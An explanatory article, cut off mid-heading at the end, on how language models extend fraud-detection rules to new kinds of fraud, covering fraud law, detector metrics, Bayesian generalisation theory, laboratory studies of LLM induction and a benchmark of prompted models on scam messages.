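# How language models extend known fraud rules to new kinds of fraud

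## Fraud, rules and what it means to go beyond them

Fraud is dishonest deception meant to bring a gain or cause a loss, though legal definitions vary by country. It is very common. *The Fisher Fraud report* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, quotes a British estimate of 4.1 million offences in the year to June 2025. Banks, telephone companies and online platforms try to catch fraud automatically, and for years they relied mostly on rules. A rule is a stated condition for calling something fraud, such as "asks for payment in gift cards". Fraudsters also come up with schemes that the rule writers did not have in mind, and the rules do not cover these.

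A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a rule against one scheme, the model will often flag a different scheme that the rule does not describe, because its training text contained a great deal about how people cheat one another. Researchers call this generalisation, which means giving the right label to cases that the supplied rules or examples do not cover. A model under-generalises when it misses a new fraud because the fraud does not resemble known ones, and over-generalises when it flags honest conduct because the conduct superficially resembles a known fraud.

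Legislators met this problem long before programmers did, and they have argued about it in some detail.

### What makes something fraud

The Fraud Act 2006 is the main fraud statute in the United Kingdom. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss. A representation is false if it is wrong or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be. It can be stated or implied. Gain and loss cover only money and other property, but a gain can be temporary and can include keeping what one already has. Two other sections cover people who dishonestly hide information they have a legal duty to disclose and people who abuse a position of financial trust.

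The offence depends on what the fraudster does and intends, and hardly at all on how the victim reacts. The Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), a set of official notes on the statute, explains that the intended gain or loss need not happen. Someone who pays with a card he has no right to use falsely claims authority to use it, whether or not the shopkeeper believes him. The notes also give the example of phishing emails, which are sent to large groups of people, supposedly by a bank, and ask for account details. Sending them is fraud even if every recipient deletes them.

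The statute doesn't define dishonesty, so the courts have had to supply a test. The present test, set out in the legal guide *Fraud by False Representation*, has two steps: establishing what the defendant actually knew or believed, and deciding whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The Court of Appeal confirmed it in the case of David Barton, a care-home owner who, according to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), manipulated wealthy residents into overpaying him and naming him in their wills. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a defendant realised others would think him dishonest. Applying the second step takes a general familiarity with how people behave, because nobody could turn "ordinary decent people" into a checklist.

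### Why legislators add a general clause

English law used to work more like a list. Before 2006 the Theft Acts contained eight separate deception offences, which differed mainly in what the deceiver gained, such as property, a money transfer, services or relief from a debt. The Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), which led to the new statute, describes how this went wrong in the *Preddy* case of 1996. The defendants had lied on mortgage applications, and the prosecution charged them with obtaining property "belonging to another". But the lenders had paid by bank transfer, and the credit that appeared in each borrower's account was legally a new asset that had never belonged to the lender. The House of Lords concluded, with some reluctance, that the offence did not cover what the defendants had done.

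Parliament closed the gap the same year by adding one more specific offence. The Law Commission thought further gaps were highly likely because commercial practices keep changing. A minority of an earlier law-reform committee had warned in 1966 that nobody could be certain any list of deceptions was complete. Lord Hardwicke had made much the same point in a 1759 letter, writing that "Fraud is infinite" and that a court that strictly defined its forms would be "perpetually eluded by new schemes". The 2006 statute abolished the old deception offences and replaced them with a general one.

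By most accounts the change worked. The Ministry of Justice's *Post-Legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022) records that prosecutors had used the general offence against wine scams, land banking and the filming of movies in cinemas, and that they could respond to new behaviour without waiting for a new law. The ministry gathered these views from police, prosecutors and other government bodies, which have good reason to favour a wide offence, and no defence lawyers appear among the contributors. Still, the more recent Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, in *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026), seems to have reached a similar view. According to Simmons & Simmons, it found the statute broadly fit for purpose and adequate for the vast majority of new frauds. It nevertheless suggested a specific offence of identity-based impersonation.

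American securities law has a similar history. The original bills behind the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 listed particular market practices, such as short sales, for the regulator to control, and then added a clause about other devices. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a spokesman for the drafters, who paraphrased that clause as "Thou shalt not devise any other cunning devices" and called it a catch-all for new forms of manipulation. Under the final version of the clause, the Securities and Exchange Commission issued Rule 10b-5, titled *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948) in the online Code of Federal Regulations. The rule's first clause names no particular scheme and forbids anyone "to employ any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud" in connection with buying or selling a security. The rule also prohibits untrue or misleading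 statements of material fact and any course of business that operates as a fraud.

General clauses can make it hard to know what is forbidden. Representatives of the securities industry complained in 1934 that the draft was so vague the regulator might outlaw anything. The Law Commission had the same worry about conspiracy to defraud, an older English crime that covers almost any dishonest agreement to gain at another's expense. People in a market economy often gain legitimately at one another's expense, so only the word "dishonest" separates the crime from ordinary business. The Law Commission thought this gave juries, prosecutors and citizens too little guidance. It rejected a general offence of dishonesty and recommended the narrower formula that the 2006 statute is based on.

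These clauses are limited mostly by the state of mind they require. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the American catch-all covers knowing or intentional misconduct but not carelessness. British law requires dishonesty and intention. Courts can hear witnesses on these questions, but one City of London Police team told the Ministry of Justice that intent is still difficult to prove because fraudsters often set up "a veneer of legitimate business activity". An automatic detector usually has to decide from a message or a payment record in a fraction of a second.

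### From checklists to language models

The simplest detector is a fixed-rule system. A programmer writes a set of conditions, for example that a message contains the word "parcel", the word "fee" and a link, and the computer flags any message that meets all of them. *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI*, an article from the US Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement programme, calls such systems "digital checklists". They are fast, cheap to run and easy to explain to a customer, but they are also easy to evade. A fraudster can send variants to his own phones, see which ones arrive, and work out what the rule catches. He can then write "balance" instead of "fee", or ask for £990 if a bank holds every transfer above £1,000.

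The next kind of detector is a classifier trained on labelled cases. Engineers collect past messages that investigators have marked as fraudulent or honest, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its output matches those labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to write the conditions. The classifier can detect combinations of signs that no programmer would have thought of, and changing one word will not usually defeat it. But it learns only from the labelled cases. If most of the fraudulent texts contained shortened links, the classifier will rely on those links and may miss a fraud that has none.

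A language model starts from somewhere else, and three terms describe how people build one and put it to use.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. The text includes police warnings, court reports, newspaper stories about swindlers, and many ordinary messages from banks and delivery firms. The model gains its background knowledge this way, before anyone gives it a rule about fraud.

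Prompting means giving a model a task in words, without changing its weights. The user writes out the fraud rule, pastes in a message and asks whether the message is fraudulent. The prompt can include a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting).

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, and it changes the model's weights. A bank might fine-tune a model on several thousand messages that its own investigators have labelled. Like a trained classifier, the resulting model depends on the labels, but it also has background knowledge from its earlier training.

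An ordinary trained classifier learns what fraud is entirely from labelled cases, whereas a prompted language model is given a short rule in words and interprets it almost entirely through what it learned in pre-training. FedPayments Improvement expects this to help with subtle cues of manipulation that rule-based systems miss, and Google similarly claims that language models recognise new financial scams. However, the Federal Reserve article contains no measurements of detection and hedges most of its claims with "may". It also recommends running the new tools alongside the old ones.

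A language model that extends a fraud rule has to judge how widely the rule was meant to apply, a problem that fixed rules do not have. A rule about parcel fees might be meant narrowly, because another team handles bank scams, or as an example of a wider problem, and the wording alone does not show which. Worked examples help somewhat. According to the size principle in learning theory, the more examples there are that all fit a narrow rule, the more strongly they favour it over a wider one.

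### Three degrees of novelty

Fraud can be new in different ways, and a detector that handles one kind of novelty may fail badly at another. Suppose someone wrote the rule "flag texts that demand a fee to release a parcel" after seeing messages like this one: "We are holding your parcel. Pay the £1.99 release fee here." The link opens a copy of a delivery company's website, which collects the victim's card details.

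The mildest change is new wording for a known scheme, as in "Your item missed today's van. Settle the £1.45 shortfall and we'll send it on." A keyword filter that checks for "parcel", "fee" and "release" lets this message through because it contains none of those words. A person applying the rule would hardly notice that the rule needed interpreting, since the scheme is the same. A language model needs little more than a good vocabulary to connect the message to the known scheme.

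To catch a new scheme within a known category, a model has to go beyond the rule as written. A category of fraud is a group of schemes that share a method of deceiving, and the parcel text belongs to impersonation. The Ministry of Justice describes a man jailed in August 2021 for sending bulk texts in the names of Royal Mail, two banks and two mobile networks. He also sent texts in the name of HMRC, the British tax authority, suggesting that the recipient might be eligible for a COVID-19 grant. The grant text doesn't mention a parcel, and it offers money instead of demanding it, so the parcel rule as written does not cover it. But in both schemes the sender poses as an organisation people trust, directs them to a fake website and collects their details. A model that flags the grant text because of the parcel rule has treated that rule as describing one instance of impersonation.

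A new fraud can also belong to a different category from the known one. Suppose a company sends this text under its own name: "Own a share of our parcel lockers. £250 earns you £40 a week, guaranteed. Offer closes Friday." The lockers do not exist. The company is selling a fake investment and impersonating nobody. Apart from the word "parcel", the text shares only one thing with the original scheme, which is that someone is lying to get money. That is very nearly the offence in section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*. To extend the parcel rule to this text, a model has to generalise from the rule to the idea of fraud itself, then apply that idea to investments.

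The locker text is so far from the rule that the model may not be extending the rule at all, and might have flagged the text without it. Running the same model on the same messages with and without the rule would test this. Fake investments are far older than computers, and any large body of training text will include many examples, so the model has probably seen similar schemes even though the rule doesn't mention them. A scheme that appeared only after the developers had collected their training text would be a harder test.

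The boundaries between categories of fraud are also unclear. A text that begins "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone" and ends with a request for money could count as impersonation, or as a separate category of family-emergency scams. The choice of categories therefore partly determines how impressive a result across them looks.

Consider an honest message that reads, "Your parcel from Osaka has reached our depot. Import VAT and handling come to £14.20. Please pay before we deliver." Delivery companies really do collect such charges, but this text fits the rule exactly because it demands a fee to release a parcel. Read literally, the rule is therefore both too narrow and too wide. A model that applied it according to its purpose would have to flag the grant text, which the wording misses, and allow this one, which the wording covers.

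The honest text differs from the fraudulent one in the legal elements of fraud. Its statement is true, and the sender means only to collect a charge that is owed. A detector can't establish either fact from the wording, however well it handles language, because a careful fraudster can copy the genuine message exactly and change only the link. It also needs information such as the address behind the link, the sender's number, or whether the recipient has ordered anything from Japan.

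### Counting the mistakes

Four measures describe how well a detector performs. Recall is the share of fraud cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud. The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which ranges from 0 to 1: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two values, so a detector has a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high.

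People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. Suppose a telephone company screens 100,000 messages, 1% of them fraudulent, with a detector that has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The detector finds 900 of the 1,000 frauds. Even with a false positive rate of only 5%, it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest messages. Precision is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%, so more than five of every six flags are wrong. F1 is about 0.26.

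The cause is the base rate, the share of fraud among all messages. On a test set of 100,000 messages, half of them fraudulent, the same detector would flag 45,000 frauds and only 2,500 honest messages. Its precision would rise to about 95% and its F1 to 0.92. Researchers often build test sets with far more fraud than real traffic contains because they need enough fraudulent cases to measure performance. Precision and F1 from such a set do not carry over to a telephone network. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided the test messages resemble the real ones. For half the flags in the original example to be right at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

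Whether that is necessary depends on what happens after a flag. A mistaken flag does little harm if it only puts a small warning beside a text, but it can do a lot if it freezes a bank account.

A detector can have high recall and still miss every new kind of fraud. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent messages are familiar parcel texts and the other 100 are fake investments, which are new. A detector that catches every parcel text but no fake investments has a recall of 90%, the same as one that catches 90% of each.

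## How far a few examples should stretch, in theory and in laboratory tasks

Three parcel-fee texts given as examples of fraud don't settle how widely to read the word, and neither does a written rule against such texts. "Fraud" could mean parcel-fee texts only, impersonation in general, or every kind of deceit for gain. Cognitive psychologists have studied the same problem for decades. For example, a child who hears adults call two or three animals "dog" has to work out which other animals the word covers. One well-known answer uses probability theory to calculate how strongly a few examples support each reading.

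### The size principle

The theory treats each reading as a hypothesis about which cases belong to the category. Before seeing any examples, the learner gives every hypothesis h a prior probability, p(h), which reflects background knowledge about the categories people usually have in mind. The learner then rules out any hypothesis that excludes one of the examples. To choose among the rest, the learner works out how probable the examples would be if each hypothesis were true.

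Suppose somebody picked the examples at random from the category itself. If the category has |h| members, any particular member had a 1/|h| chance of coming up, and a particular series of n examples had a chance of (1/|h|)ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, multiplies this by the prior:

p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives probabilities that add up to 1. The size principle follows from this formula, because small categories become more probable relative to large ones with every further example that fits both. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the principle with a list containing Austin, Dallas and Houston. The list could be a sample of American cities, but then it would be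 odd for all three to be in Texas.

The learner judges a new case by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. The case certainly belongs if every remaining hypothesis contains it. If only the widest one does, the probability that the case belongs equals the probability of that hypothesis.

All this assumes that the examples were drawn from the category. If a clerk instead takes messages from an inbox without regard to whether they are fraudulent, and then marks the frauds, a run of parcel texts reflects what was in the inbox. It is not evidence that the clerk has a narrow idea of fraud. The hypotheses that fit the examples keep their prior weights relative to one another, however many examples arrive.

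### A worked example with parcel texts

This example uses invented numbers. It compares three hypotheses about what a user means by "fraud", each contained in the next. A hypothesis's "size" is the number of distinct kinds of message it covers.

| Hypothesis | Size | Prior | After one parcel-fee text | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel-fee texts | 10 | 0.2 | 85% | 99.85% |
| Impersonating any organisation | 100 | 0.3 | 13% | 0.15% |
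| Any deceit for gain | 1,000 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0002% |

After one parcel-fee text, the products are 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.02, 0.3 × 1/100 = 0.003 and 0.5 × 1/1,000 = 0.0005, which total 0.0235. In a romance scam, the fraudster pretends to be in love with the victim and then asks for money. He impersonates no organisation, so only the widest hypothesis contains his messages. The probability that the user's category includes them is 0.0005 ÷ 0.0235, or about 2%, although the widest hypothesis started with the highest probability, 50%. After three parcel-fee texts, the probability falls to about one in 400,000. The probability for a fake bank text is higher because two of the hypotheses contain it, but it still falls from 15% after one example to 0.15% after three.

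Adding a single romance scam to the three parcel texts reverses this. Neither of the narrower hypotheses includes romance scams, so the probability of each drops to zero and that of "any deceit for gain" rises to 100%. The category now also includes fake investments, although none of the examples was one. A text impersonating the tax office would have widened the category less. After one parcel text and one tax text, the impersonation hypothesis has a probability of about 98%, and the chance that the category includes romance scams is still less than 2%.

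The jump to certainty depends on the list having only three hypotheses. Suppose the learner also considers "parcel-fee texts or romance scams, and nothing else", with a size of 20 and a prior of one in a million. After one example of each scheme, this hypothesis has a probability of about 0.5%. After three parcel texts and one romance scam, it has a probability of about 93%, and the chance that the category includes fake investments falls from certainty to 7%. Any set of examples therefore supports a category that contains little else, and only a low prior can count against that category. Language models may have a prior of roughly this kind. Wang (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, taught models made-up numerical concepts through labelled examples and found that they did better on concepts with simpler logical definitions. That preference should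 count against categories defined with an "or".

A user can also change the prior by stating a purpose, which can widen or narrow the category. Suppose the prompt adds, "We want to stop anyone who tricks our customers out of money," and this raises the prior for the widest hypothesis to 0.98, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. A romance scam then has a 47% chance of being included after one parcel text, but only about a 0.01% chance after three. A few narrow examples therefore outweigh even a very strong statement of purpose if the learner assumes they were picked at random from the category. Saying that the examples are only illustrations would help more, because the size principle would no longer apply and the romance scam would stay at 98% however many parcel texts followed.

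People rarely pick examples at random. A bank employee who writes a prompt will probably paste in whatever customers complained about that week. If half of all complaints concern parcel texts, three examples will all be parcel texts one time in eight, even when the employee is interested in every kind of fraud. Under the size principle, with all 1,000 kinds of message treated as equally likely, the chance would be one in a million. A model that followed the principle strictly would interpret the employee's request far too narrowly. More varied examples would be an easy remedy. Borderline examples, which guidance for policy writers often recommends, also help, because both kinds rule out more hypotheses than another typical case would.

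### The number game

Psychologists test these ideas with a task called the number game. A computer program produces a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule, and the participant says whether certain other numbers also fit the rule. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, most people accept 32 and reject 12, though both are even. The range contains seven powers of two and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours powers of two.

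Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave this task to o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. They used 255 sets of one to four numbers for which people's answers were already in a public dataset. For each set, they asked o1-mini ten times about every number from 1 to 100, then compared its share of "yes" answers with the human figures and a Bayesian model's predictions. The Bayesian model's hypotheses included mathematical rules, such as "multiples of five", and intervals, such as "20 to 30".

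People and o1-mini differed most when they saw only one example. Given a single number, people accepted some numbers close to it and some that shared a property with it, while o1-mini rarely accepted any other number. Its answers moved closer to the Bayesian predictions as it saw more examples, and with four it matched them about as well as people did. Bazigaran and Sohn measured the gaps on a scale from 0, for identical patterns of answers, to 1. On average, people were 0.36 from the Bayesian model and o1-mini was 0.56.

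They then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which version came closest to o1-mini. The closest was a version with no prior, at 0.42. This helps explain the trouble with single examples, because without a prior the smallest category that fits always scores highest, and the smallest category containing 43 is just the number 43. A fraud detector that worked this way, given one parcel text, would flag only copies of that text.

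The results for people are less clear. Removing the size principle from the standard Bayesian model slightly narrowed the gap between its answers and people's, from 0.36 to 0.33. When Bazigaran and Sohn kept the size principle and tuned the model's other settings to the human data, the gap fell to 0.30. So the theory describes people fairly well overall, but this experiment gives little support to the size principle in particular.

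Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the size principle in language models more directly. They checked whether a model's yes-or-no answers moved closer to the smallest category that fit the examples as the number of examples grew. They used a number game and a new game with 500 well-known cities, where the hidden category might be "cities in Europe" or "capitals". They tested five models on both games, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Given only a plain question, the models mostly did no better than answering at random or always saying "yes". Llama-3-8B said "yes" to 85% of the number questions, compared with 24% for people.

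When the same researchers listed the relevant properties of each number in the prompt, for example that 64 is even, ends in 4 and is a perfect square, GPT-4o's answers in the number game closely followed the human pattern. GPT-4o could already identify such properties almost perfectly when asked about them one at a time (an F1 of 0.98), but it had not used them to narrow down the category. Asking it to reason step by step, after two worked examples, had a similar effect. The smaller models improved less consistently, and one, Gemma-2-9B, showed no clear pattern.

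These experiments found both errors that matter in fraud detection. Llama-3-8B generalised far too broadly, while o1-mini generalised too narrowly from single examples. Bazigaran and Sohn also tested Llama-3-8B and found that at some settings it accepted nearly every number. All of these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may well do better. The finding about listed properties seems more likely to last, because it concerns what a prompt should contain. The equivalent for fraud would be to describe how the parcel text works (the sender poses as a known company, asks for a trivial sum and links to a copied website) before asking about a new message. Neither team tried anything like this.

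### Reasoning from robins to birds

Older research examines how people extend a property from one kind of thing to another. Participants learn, for instance, that robins have "property P" and judge how likely it is that sparrows, or all birds, have it too. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023) reports two large experiments of this kind with people and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models.

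In the first experiment, 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the stronger of two arguments. The 792 pairs of arguments were about mammals, birds and vehicles and covered 11 patterns that psychologists had described in human reasoning. GPT-3.5 did poorly, and its choices often seemed to depend on the order of the two arguments. GPT-4 matched people on most of the patterns that people showed reliably. It rated an argument from robins to sparrows as stronger than one from robins to geese, and it treated a typical bird as better evidence than a penguin for a claim about all birds.

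GPT-4 failed on non-monotonicity, in which an extra example weakens an argument. If flies have property P, bees may well have it. If orangutans also have it, people tend to become less confident about bees, because the property no longer seems specific to insects. GPT-4 preferred the argument with the extra example in all three domains, and its written explanations often included the mistaken idea that more examples must strengthen a conclusion.

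Han and colleagues think people reason this way because they assume that whoever supplies the examples is trying to be helpful. In another of their examples, which is closer to the parcel texts, someone who wanted to convey that all mammals have a property would be unlikely to mention a tiger and then a lion, so adding the lion makes "all mammals" less likely. GPT-4 may not have considered how the examples were chosen. A model with this weakness could be more confident that the user wants to catch every kind of fraud after seeing three parcel texts than after seeing one, which is the opposite of what the size principle implies. The mistake would do less damage if the user had merely pasted in the week's complaints.

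In the second experiment, Han and colleagues had 610 people rate single arguments from 0 to 100 and compared their ratings with the models' on 1,168 arguments. When the conclusion was about one kind of animal or vehicle, GPT-4 predicted the human ratings nearly as well as a formula psychologists designed for the purpose. It did worse when the conclusion was about a whole class. For arguments from one mammal to all mammals, its ratings bore no relation to the human ones, and GPT-3.5 did better. The researchers guess that OpenAI's later training on human feedback made GPT-4 reluctant to go beyond established facts. A chat version of GPT-3.5 with similar training mentioned neutrality or the difficulty of deciding in almost a quarter of its answers about whole classes. Such caution is often welcome in a chatbot, but a fraud detector has to generalize beyond known cases when a new scheme appears.

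### What numbers and animals leave out

Fraud differs from these tasks in ways that could make it easier or harder for a language model. The most important difference is probably that fraud has a name. Han and colleagues deliberately left their property unnamed so that nobody could rely on facts about it. When a prompt uses the word "fraud", the model can draw on what it already knows about fraud, so a model that does badly with unnamed properties could still do well here.

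Other differences make fraud harder than the number game. Fraudsters work hard to make their messages look honest, while everyone who can do arithmetic agrees on which numbers are powers of two. The sizes in the parcel example also had to be invented, because nobody can count the possible kinds of fraud the way one can count the numbers in a category.

Participants in the number game see only numbers that belong to the category, whereas a bank can also supply honest messages as examples of what not to flag. An honest demand for import VAT, placed beside a fraudulent one, would rule out the hypothesis "any text that asks for a fee on a parcel", which no number of fraudulent examples could do. Learning from both kinds of example may call for a different theory, since Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, note that the leading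 models of how people sort things into categories differ in kind from the leading models of how people generalise.

These studies also measure success differently from fraud detection. They mostly score a model by how closely it agrees with people, though Han and colleagues accept that a model might disagree because it reasons better than people do. In fraud detection there is usually a correct answer, and people often get it wrong.

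### Rules and resemblance

A learner can classify a new case by finding a rule that separates the known examples, or by checking which known examples the new case most resembles. Psychologists call these rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used a simple test to distinguish the two in transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

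Their test is easy to recreate with text messages. Suppose a model is given a parcel text and a tax text with genuine links, both labelled honest, and a tax text with a fake link, labelled fraudulent. It must then classify a parcel text with a fake link. The link alone explains all three labels, so a learner that looks for a short rule will call the new message fraudulent. A learner that goes by overall resemblance can't decide, because the new message shares its subject with an honest example and its fake link with a fraudulent one.

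Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data, where each item was a pair of numerical patterns. They supplied the three labelled combinations either by training the network on them, which stored the information in its weights, or by putting them in the network's input alongside the new item, as few-shot prompting does. Researchers call the second method in-context learning. Networks that had learned the combinations in their weights always followed the rule, while networks that had them only in context split their answers evenly, as they would if they were going by resemblance.

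A large language model with 70 billion weights behaved differently when the researchers gave it the same kind of test in words, with colours and shapes as the two features and nonsense words as the labels. It leaned partly towards the rule even though the examples were only in its prompt. A model with 7 billion weights leaned less towards it, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on resemblance.

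Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language contains many patterns in which only one feature matters, and that large models learn from pre-training to look for them. To test whether training data could have this effect, they trained a small transformer on artificial sequences that could be solved only by following a rule. It then followed rules in context on new sequences too. Making the small networks bigger without changing their training data did not lead them to follow rules. This is good evidence that the right training data can produce rule-following, though it doesn't prove that language produced it in the 70-billion-weight model. The team could not repeat the test of learning in weights on the language models, because that would have required controlling their training data.

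A learner that follows a rule does well only if the rule is right. Chan and colleagues designed their data with one feature that predicted the label and one that was irrelevant, so the shortest rule was also the right one. In a bank's records, the shortest rule may be one that fits only by accident, such as "flag shortened links". A learner that goes by resemblance might still catch a fraud without such a link, because it resembles known frauds in many other ways.

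Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, studied how five small language models find what a few examples have in common. They gave each model lists of four words from one category, such as birds or sports, and measured how the first three words changed the model's internal representation of the fourth. Each representation is a long list of numbers, and directions in the space of such lists correspond to features such as "living thing" or "food".

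A single fixed formula predicted the change well. It averaged the representations of the four words, then strengthened some features and weakened others in the same way for every list. On new lists it reached more than 80% of the accuracy possible without taking word order into account, and it also worked for categories that the researchers had left out when fitting it. A more flexible formula did no better. The models therefore seem to have learned in pre-training which features usually matter when things belong together, and to apply this to every list rather than work out afresh what matters in each one. When the researchers added the typical change for a category to a model's internal state, the model became more likely to produce other members of that category.

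On this account, a model can reach a result similar to the one the Bayesian theory predicts without listing and comparing hypotheses. The mechanism can only combine features that the model already represents, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. This may not matter much for most new frauds, because fraudsters tend to reuse old elements such as a trusted name or a false deadline. The experiments covered only familiar categories and models with at most 7 billion weights, so it is not yet known whether the account holds when a large model handles a subtle category like fraud.

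### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

Someone with a collection of labelled frauds can put a few in the prompt or fine-tune a model on all of them. Recent studies suggest that the better choice depends on how much the new cases differ from the old ones.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and several co-workers gave pre-trained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested them on questions that required different kinds of generalisation. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. Fine-tuned models can generalise surprisingly narrowly. In a well-known case, the reversal, a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. The team also found exceptions, including some reversals that fine-tuned models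 handled well because the fact was part of a larger body of connected knowledge.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models (2026)* also compared fine-tuning with examples in the prompt, using artificial languages whose strings follow a small set of grammatical rules. Here, fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language the models had just learned. It also brought models of different sizes and makers to a similar level, whereas their results with prompts varied widely. The comparison allowed at most 32 examples in the prompt because some of the models could not take more.

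These results are compatible. A new string from the same language is like a new wording for a known scheme, and a bank with thousands of labelled parcel texts would expect fine-tuning to help most with more parcel texts. Lampinen and Chaudhry tested models on conclusions further from the training data, which is closer to what recognizing a new scheme requires. However, artificial strings are very different from scam messages, and neither study used fraud examples.

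The variety of the training data matters as well as its quantity. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the present one. A network could predict these sequences by memorising the chains in its training data and identifying which one produced each sequence. It could also estimate the pattern from the sequence itself, which works even for chains that were not in the training data.

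The number of different chains determined which method the network ended up with. With few chains, it memorised them and failed on new ones, even though it was continually given fresh sequences from the chains it knew. With very many chains, it learned the general method and kept it. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method but lost it as training went on, because memorising worked slightly better on the training data. Gibson and colleagues traced the two methods to different circuits in the network.

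If something similar happens when a bank fine-tunes a fraud detector, thousands more messages from the same five schemes would do little to help it recognise a sixth, and longer training could make it worse at this. The comparison is loose because a pre-trained language model starts with far more knowledge than these tiny networks. Lampinen and Chaudhry offer a more direct remedy for narrow fine-tuning. They put training examples in a model's prompt, have it draw inferences from them, and add those inferences to the training data, which improved generalisation in their tests. For fraud, this would mean asking the model what else a parcel-fee scam suggests about how people cheat one another, then training it on both the answers and the original texts.

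## Tests of prompted models on scam messages

A prompt that contains the word "scam" lets a model use what it learned about cheating in training, which the laboratory tasks did not allow. Researchers have tested many such prompts on real and invented messages. Some prompts gave no guidance beyond the word itself, while others added warning signs, a rule or a few labelled examples.

### 2,742 messages and three labels

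*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more thorough tests. The researchers took 1,270 messages from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something they received is a scam, and 615 from Google image searches for phrases such as "fake delivery SMS". They also asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, for screenshots of legitimate messages. The workers sent 857, but the researchers labelled 279 of them as scams.

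The finished collection has 1,295 scams, 645 clean messages and 802 uncertain ones. A message is uncertain if even an expert could not tell whether it was a scam without outside information, such as the sender's address or the page behind a link. The honest parcel text asking for import VAT and a fraudster's word-for-word copy of it would probably both belong in this group.

The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral, all from 2023 or 2024. The simplest prompt listed the three labels and asked the model to choose one, without defining a scam. The team scored the models by micro-F1, which pools the three labels before calculating precision and recall. When every message has one correct label and gets one answer, micro-F1 is the share of messages that the model labels correctly.

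| Model, simplest prompt | Micro-F1 | Scams caught | Clean messages recognised | Uncertain messages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "scam" every time | 0.472 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.470 | 58.5% | 11.5% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.482 | 98.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.497 | 95.8% | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.504 | 91.7% | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.573 | 82.9% | 11.0% | 53.1% |
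| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.610 | 91.9% | 42.6% | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.616 | 87.8% | 32.9% | 42.3% |
| "ChatGPT 4o1" | 0.641 | 92.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% |

The model at the bottom is presumably o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The ninth model, Mixtral 8x7B, is missing because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent.

Llama 3 8B caught 98.5% of the scams, more than any other model, because it called nearly every message a scam. It gave that label to about 2,640 of the 2,742 messages and recognised only 12 of the 645 clean ones. Its micro-F1 is only one point higher than that of a program that always answers "scam". Its high recall is therefore almost no evidence that a small model with no rules can tell fraud from honest business.

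The o1 result is much better evidence, because the model recognised more than half of the clean messages and caught 92% of the scams. The prompt described no schemes, yet o1 caught 120 of 121 package-delivery scams, 178 of 188 fake job offers and 58 of 64 investment scams. It did worse on fake online shops, catching 67 of 92. Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that these messages depend on links the model could not look up. All of these schemes are old, though, and probably appeared many times in the model's training text.

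Even o1 failed to recognize about four in ten legitimate messages as legitimate. In ordinary traffic, where legitimate messages vastly outnumber scams, errors at that rate would far outnumber correct warnings.

### What a model should do when nobody can tell

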